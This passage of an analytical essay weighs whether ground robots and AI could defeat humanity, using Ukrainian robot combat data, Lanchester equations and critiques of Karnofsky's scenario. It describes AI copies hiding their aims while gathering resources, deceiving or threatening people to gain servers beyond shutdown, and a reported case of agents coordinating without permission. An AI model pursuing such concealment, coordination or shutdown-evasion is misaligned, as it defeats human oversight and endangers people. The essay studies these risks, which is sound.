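Two days is plausible, because the 5-kilowatt-hour battery in the earlier driving example would run a camera, radio and computer drawing 100 watts for 50 hours. Driving 5 kilometres over broken ground would use about a fifth of the battery and leave enough for 40 hours. A robot that mostly sits still therefore needs little energy, about 2.5 kilowatt-hours a day. A small generator makes about that much from a litre of diesel, which weighs less than a soldier's daily water.

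But the robot needed about 22 recharges in 45 days, and each time either somebody brought it power or it left its post. It had regular help in holding off the advance, and drones were presumably watching the ground around it.

Most ground robots don't last nearly as long. The Deccan Herald gives a typical lifetime of about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy finds and destroys the machine. The two accounts can both be true, because a flat battery ends a mission without destroying the robot, and a hidden robot is much safer than one crossing open ground. The corps also had a reason to publicise its best result. If a robot runs the same risk p of destruction every day, its chance of lasting 45 days is

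P(45 days) = (1 − p)⁴⁵

For an even chance, the daily risk has to be about 1.5 percent.

The daily risk also determines whether an army could hold a whole front this way. Ukraine's front is about 1,200 kilometres long, so one armed robot every 300 metres would mean 4,000 posts, with nothing behind them. The table shows how many robots such a line would lose in 30 days if the army replaced each loss immediately.

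| Daily chance of losing each robot | Chance that one lasts 45 days | Robots lost per month at 4,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64% | 1,200 |
| 2% | 40% | 2,400 |
| 5% | 10% | 6,000 |
| 20% | 0.004% | 24,000 |

If Ukraine did receive 25,000 robots in half a year, about 4,200 a month, that supply could cover a daily loss of 3.5 percent, but only if every robot were used for guard duty and none for supply runs. Many of them are unarmed carriers. A robot line therefore looks possible if the machines survive about as well as the one in the corps's account, and impossible if they survive only a few days. Loss rates for armed robots in fixed positions would help more than another record, but nobody has published any.

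### Why soldiers have to follow

A wheeled robot with a machine gun can stop people from crossing the field in front of it, but it can't see into the cellar behind it or follow somebody down a trench. After visiting NC13, Reuters reported that ground robots struggle with physical obstacles and can't clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can. An attacker hasn't secured a position if one enemy soldier is still alive in a dugout, and that soldier may be able to disable the robot by cutting a cable or throwing a blanket over its camera.

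Tollast told CNN that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory and compared them to tanks without infantry support. Tanks struggle in towns and trenches because people can approach from places the crew can't see. More robots and cameras would reduce similar blind spots in a robot force, but would also add communication links, batteries and things to repair. Small drones could search rooms with open doors.

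Somebody also has to take prisoners into custody, search them and treat the wounded. In 2025 drones could guide two Russians across open ground because Ukrainian soldiers were waiting at the other end. If 50 men had surrendered at once, or some of them had changed their minds on the way, a few robots with explosives would have had few options other than letting them go or killing them.

Robots also need resupply and repair. When a robot's battery runs down or its ammunition runs out at a captured trench, a person usually has to come forward or the robot has to drive back through the same dangerous ground. Other robots can bring supplies, but a person at the post normally unloads them. A robot also needs a tow if it gets stuck in mud and a mechanic if it breaks a wheel.

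NC13 prepares and modifies its machines in a cramped workshop near the front, and Reuters reports that similar workshops have opened along the whole line. A robot force without people would have to automate this work too. It would need to diagnose damage that differs from machine to machine, find parts and work with hands or tools in a confined space. None of the attacks tested these skills, which are very different from driving or shooting.

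The Third Army Corps itself wants robots to replace only about a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026. Biletskyi says that infantry already do only a tenth of the tasks they did before drones became widespread. Even if the corps succeeds, about two-thirds of those troops will remain, and the robots will have created more work for pilots, mechanics and the people who maintain the communications links.

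## Could such a force defeat humanity? Karnofsky's argument and its critics

One of the best-known arguments that AI could defeat humanity barely depends on robots, which seem far from able to do so while they need soldiers to unload their supplies and mechanics to fix their wheels. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could win by outnumbering them and gathering more resources. By defeat he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He asks only whether AI systems could succeed, not whether they would ever try.

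### Numbers, a shared aim and a head start

The argument starts with the number of copies. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it, so a company that has just trained one has enough hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes that training the first system with human-level skills takes 10³⁰ calculations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so

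copies running for a year = 10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 300 million

The AI copies would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. Each copy could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, and the copies could earn money to rent hardware to run more copies.

The inputs are very uncertain. If running a copy took ten times as much computing and training took no more, the same hardware would run only 30 million copies. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* checked the claim another way. He reasoned that about as much computing as it takes to train a language model can generate roughly as much text as the model learned from, which for GPT-3 was already a significant fraction of the text on the internet. He largely accepted Karnofsky's conclusion but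 expected the number of copies to level off as developers ran short of new training data and built larger models, which take more computing to run.

Karnofsky's argument also requires the copies to share an aim. He asks readers to suppose that people, "for some weird reason", keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow them, but he doesn't defend this premise in the essay.

Finally, the systems have to gather resources before open conflict begins. If they revealed their aim too early, people could attack or switch off the few places that house most of the servers. Karnofsky imagines that they mostly behave well while companies put them to work throughout the economy, and that they meanwhile acquire an "AI headquarters", his term for property where they can run servers and factories without interference. They might get it by paying, deceiving or threatening people who would own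 it on paper, or by secretly using a company's servers. He compares this with a revolution, in which most rebels avoid hopeless early attacks and then join quickly once they see a chance of winning.

He calls these scenarios speculative, and their probabilities are hard to estimate. A plan to hide for years while buying land, hardware and political influence could fail in many ways. But while a drone that fails at one step of the engagement chain has usually failed altogether, a large population of AI systems could try several routes to the same resources. Having several routes doesn't help much if one failed attempt alerts everybody to the rest.

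### How could AI win without a body?

Karnofsky argues that AI systems could recruit human allies, operate robots and weapons remotely, and pay for whatever they need. This is his reply to the obvious objection that software has no body and people can unplug it. He asks readers to imagine a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans, about as large as our own, living on another planet and trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that we would be right to worry about them, even though they would have no physical presence on Earth.

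The comparison leaves out the fact that AI systems, unlike another planet, run on electricity from a grid that people operate and could switch off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AI systems, so his scenario depends heavily on them finding servers that people can't shut down.

In most of Karnofsky's scenario, software does the planning and people do the physical work. Robots may build or operate military equipment near the end, but they don't have to be better than infantry at seeing through walls, running or shooting. A failed robot assault near Lyman is therefore only weak evidence against his argument. Evidence that AI systems can't plan for months or keep secrets from their owners would be stronger. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), today's systems can't cause humanity to lose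 control. They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

Robots would still make the last stage easier, especially if people had already bought them. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots in homes, streets and workplaces could be "a software update away" from serving an enemy. These robots would already be near people, so they wouldn't have to get past defences such as minefields. But the warning concerns future machines that combine general intelligence with good mobility, dexterous hands and powerful onboard computers. The researchers say existing security practices could reduce the risks if manufacturers applied them properly. They also suggest building specialised robots, which would be less useful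 in a war if hijacked, rather than general-purpose ones.

### Lanchester's laws: numbers against quality

Suppose it did come to a fight between robots and soldiers. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War how numbers and quality trade off, and Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2021), in *Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*, set out the modern form of his equations. If R robots and S soldiers fire aimed shots at each other, each side loses fighters at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting:

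dS/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −sS

Here r is the number of soldiers that one robot puts out of action in a given time, and s is the number of robots that one soldier does. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

s(S₀² − S²) = r(R₀² − R²)

where S₀ and R₀ are the starting numbers. The two sides wipe each other out if rR₀² = sS₀². This is the square law, under which a side's strength is its individual effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers count twice because a larger side fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

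Under the linear law, a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers, and the sides are equal if rR₀ = sS₀. The law applies when fighters meet in a series of one-on-one duels, or when both sides fire into an area without seeing individual targets, although r and s measure something slightly different in the second case.

To match 10,000 soldiers, 1,000 robots would each have to be 100 times as effective as a soldier under the square law, but only 10 times under the linear law. The table shows who is left when one side has lost everyone.

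| Effectiveness of one robot, in soldiers | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,747 soldiers left | 5,000 soldiers left |
| 10 | 9,487 soldiers left | Nobody left |
| 50 | 7,071 soldiers left | 800 robots left |
| 100 | Nobody left | 900 robots left |
| 200 | 707 robots left | 950 robots left |

Robots 50 times as effective as a soldier would lose badly under the square law but win easily under the other. Under the square law, doubling the number of robots helps as much as making each one four times as effective, so a robot force might gain more by building more robots than by improving each one. It could also divide its enemy. If the robots fought the 10,000 soldiers in ten separate groups of 1,000, one after another, each robot would need to be only 10 times as effective as a soldier.

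### What the equations assume

The square law assumes that everyone is in range, that all fire is aimed, and that fighters know when they have put a target out of action and can quickly find another. In its basic form, it also assumes that neither side sends reinforcements and that the fight continues until one side is gone.

Terrain can easily make the first assumption false. Atkinson and colleagues describe a 1982 battle in Lebanon in which an Israeli battalion of 30 tanks approached a village on a narrow mountain road. About six Syrian tanks were waiting there. Only the leading Israeli tank could fire at a time, and the battalion withdrew after the Syrians hit three in a row. By the square law, 30 tanks should be 25 times as strong as six similar ones. In the robot example, if only 1,000 of the 10,000 soldiers could fight at a time while the rest waited to replace them, the robots would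 have to be 19 times as effective, rather than 100 times.

Armies also usually give up long before they have lost every soldier, whereas robots could fight to the last machine. This helps the robots only a little. By the same equations, if the soldiers withdrew after losing half their number, the robots would still have to be 75 times as effective. The winning side in a square-law battle does most of its killing near the end, when it loses few of its own, so ending the battle early saves it little.

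One-way drones don't fit the equations because each can attack only once. If 1,000 drones each have a 75 percent chance of hitting one person, they will hit about 750 people, however quickly the drones react. That force can't defeat 10,000 soldiers unless each explosion hits several people or the soldiers run away.

Tests of Lanchester's equations against real battles have given mixed results. Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, applied the aimed-fire equations to the American capture of Iwo Jima, adding a term for arriving troops, and found a reasonable fit. But Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, found that data from the Inchon–Seoul campaign in Korea didn't fit a single constant law. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) concluded that neither the square law nor the linear law fitted that campaign.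 Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, tried many versions on detailed daily data and found that several fitted about equally well, but none particularly well.

The equations are therefore a poor way to predict a war between robots and people, but more useful for checking claims about one. The world's armed forces have roughly 20 million people on active duty. For a million robots to beat them all in open battle, each robot would have to be worth 20 soldiers under the linear law, or 400 under the square law. No test of a real machine comes close to supporting either figure.

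### Factories, power and repair

A robot force would also have to replace its losses. If it acquired 25,000 robots every six months, the rate Ukraine hoped for in early 2026, it would need 20 years to acquire a million, even if it lost none. People make those robots, along with their chips, batteries and spare parts. Layton, in *Our New Model Robot Armies*, expects even human-led armies to need many highly skilled technicians to keep their robots working.

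Perhaps the best objection to a quick robot victory came from a commenter on the LessWrong version, who pointed out that if civilisation collapsed, the power stations would stop and so would the AI systems. The AI systems would first need robots that could replace human workers or force people to keep working. Another participant replied that they wouldn't need the whole economy at once, because they could use existing chips and scrap for decades. The first commenter thought that even this would take many thousands of humanoid robots to drive trucks, run power plants and build more robots, and that a million would probably be enough.

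Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed treating self-sufficiency as a milestone in its own right, reached when an AI population could survive and keep growing without any people. She considers it plausible within 5 to 10 years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she explained that the standard is demanding because the machines would have to run mines, factories and chip plants as well as repair themselves. Her opponent in that debate, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, thought it could take 50 years or longer and compared it with the slow progress of robotics and self-driving cars, according to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*.

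Wartime industry suggests that robot production could grow quickly. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that superintelligent AI could convert car factories to make robots and create a robot economy within months. The world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year, so if a robot took as much work as a car, those factories could make a million robots in about four days. But the factories would need retooling and new suppliers, and robots need motors and sensors that car plants don't make. During the months of conversion, the machines would still depend on human workers, who could refuse to cooperate.

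To outlast people, a robot force would need maintenance machines more than soldiers. These machines would have to be able to replace a bearing in a pump, splice a cable and climb a pylon in the rain.

### Scattered people and guerrillas

Michael Vermeer, who also led the RAND paper on robots, studied how AI might cause human extinction with an engineer and a mathematician. Their starting hypothesis, he writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for AI to wipe out. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause, but they couldn't rule it out. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. But the team thought that several engineered diseases together, or extreme deliberate warming, could in principle kill everyone.

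Vermeer lists four things the AI would need, none of which is skill in combat: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that pose the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people.

Extinction would be much harder to achieve than defeat, however. If 800,000 people were hiding in mountains and forests while machines held every city, Karnofsky would presumably say that humanity had lost. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* adds that an AI that had permanently taken control could search for survivors indefinitely. This is true only if the machines can maintain themselves. If they still relied on salvaged parts, delay would help the survivors.

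Survivors could also fight back. In a guerrilla version of Lanchester's model, hidden fighters aim at the attackers, who can't see them and spread their fire over every possible hiding place. From the equations in Atkinson and colleagues, the attackers match the guerrillas if they are better by a factor of

effectiveness needed = (2/q) × (G/R)²

where G is the number of guerrillas, R the number of robots and q the share of possible hiding places that held a guerrilla at the start. If 1,000 robots hunted 1,000 guerrillas and one hiding place in ten was occupied, each robot would have to be worth 20 guerrillas. Against 10,000 guerrillas, it would have to be worth 2,000. Better sensors would help the robots by ruling out empty hiding places, so detection probably matters more in this kind of war than speed or strength.

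Guerrillas wouldn't need to win battles either, because they could attack the power lines, data centres and charging points that a robot force depends on. These are large, fixed and hard to guard everywhere. People can live without electricity, though in far smaller numbers and much less comfort. But people in hiding would need food and medicine, and most would have no weapon that could damage an armoured machine.

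Layton thinks robots will generally give the defender an advantage, because the defender can place sensors and set up communications on familiar ground before the attack, while an invader has to do so under fire. That advantage should help human armies against a robot force that comes from outside. It would help much less against robots that already work in the cities they would attack, because there would be no border to defend.

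### Would separate AI systems cooperate?

Several readers of the LessWrong version doubted that hundreds of millions of AI systems would act together, because different companies would own them and use other AI systems to watch them. One critic argued that whatever helps AI systems trust one another should also help people supervise them. Karnofsky had suggested, for example, that AI systems could open email accounts and write to each other. The critic suggested that a person could then pretend to be an AI and ask about the plans.

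Karnofsky replied that the critic was assuming people would find powerful ways to make AI systems behave as their owners intend, and that experts disagree about whether they will. The critic answered that his point didn't depend on that assumption. He said that how easily AI systems can trust each other is related to how easily people can supervise them, so one can't simply assume that trust will be easy and supervision hard.

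Copies of the same model might find cooperation easier, since they would have the same training and perhaps the same aims. They would also be easier to catch all at once, because a test that exposed a shared aim in one copy would expose it in the others. According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found in August 2026 that separate OpenAI agents had coordinated for days without permission. This is evidence about software only.

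Rivalry also affects timing. Another commenter noted that an AI waiting for robots to improve would risk being attacked first by the next AI people build, which might have different aims. An early attack would come before the machines could run an economy, while a long wait would bring more rivals and more chances of discovery. Karnofsky's scenario is most plausible if the AIs already agree. Even if they didn't, people might not be safe, because a war between two robot forces could do enormous damage to everyone living between them.

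### AI commanders and human soldiers

People may supply the bodies that AI lacks. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, argue that future armies are more likely to have AI directing human soldiers than humans directing robots. Paul Scharre had compared human-machine teams to a centaur, which has a human head on an animal's body. Sparrow and Henschke prefer the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body.

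They argue that AI "heads" are improving faster than robot "bodies". Software can already combine reports from drones, satellites and intercepted signals, and rank the targets, but people still have to load guns, build fortifications and clear houses. They point to Amazon's warehouses, where software selects each item and its shelf, and a worker fetches it. Soldiers could drift into a similar arrangement without anyone ordering it. People tend to trust a usually reliable machine too much, and a soldier who ignores good advice endangers his comrades, so soldiers gradually come to treat the machine's advice as an order.

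The fighting in Ukraine partly supports this. Robots there still need people for physical work, but people also do much of the thinking, which makes these units centaurs. Sparrow and Henschke's prediction that minotaurs will beat centaurs is plausible where speed decides the outcome, but they cite no trial in which one fought the other. They also accept that the distinction depends on which part of a force is considered. A squad that takes orders from software is a minotaur, but if a human colonel commands the software, the battalion may still be a centaur.

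Human soldiers under AI command would remove some of a robot force's physical limits, since they can climb through a cellar window and repair a generator. But unlike robots, they could refuse to fight. They might fight very well for an AI if they thought they were serving their own country, but they would be much less likely to do so once they realised that it was trying to defeat humanity.

### A robot army in the hands of a few people

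That power to refuse is the main reason to worry more about the owners of robots than about the robots. During the attempted Moscow coup of August 1991, special forces refused an order to storm the Russian parliament building, which robots would have carried out, and the coup collapsed within days. The novelist Daniel Suarez warned in a 2013 talk that weapons that kill without a human decision could concentrate power in very few hands, because a ruler would no longer have to persuade large numbers of soldiers to obey.

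This danger is probably nearer than Karnofsky's, because fewer things have to go wrong. The machines' owners give the orders, so the machines don't have to develop aims of their own or agree with one another. Most people would go on working under the new government, so the machines don't have to run an economy without them. And the force has to overpower only one country, rather than the whole world. Remotely controlled robots could already do some of this, although each would need a loyal operator.

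The main question is how many loyal people a ruler would need. Layton quotes an Australian general's estimate that by 2030 a battlegroup of about 1,200 soldiers might need only 250 to 300, working with several thousand robots. That would cut the number of soldiers who could refuse orders by about three quarters, but it would still leave a few hundred in every battlegroup, plus the technicians and programmers who support them. Mechanics could halt a robot army almost as effectively as mutinying soldiers if they stopped charging its batteries. The check on a ruler would disappear only once robots or AI systems did this work too, and by then the force would also be much closer to the self-sufficiency that Karnofsky's scenario requires.

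People other than the owners might also control the robots. Vermeer and colleagues consider robots hijacked by hostile states, organised groups and individuals, with states doing the worst damage. If one country's firms dominate the market, as the RAND team fears Chinese firms might in humanoid robots, they could also build hidden controls into the machines they sell abroad. Layton writes that small, wealthy countries could field larger forces than populous, poor ones, so more governments might be able to threaten their neighbours. Human armies with their own robots would still oppose these forces.
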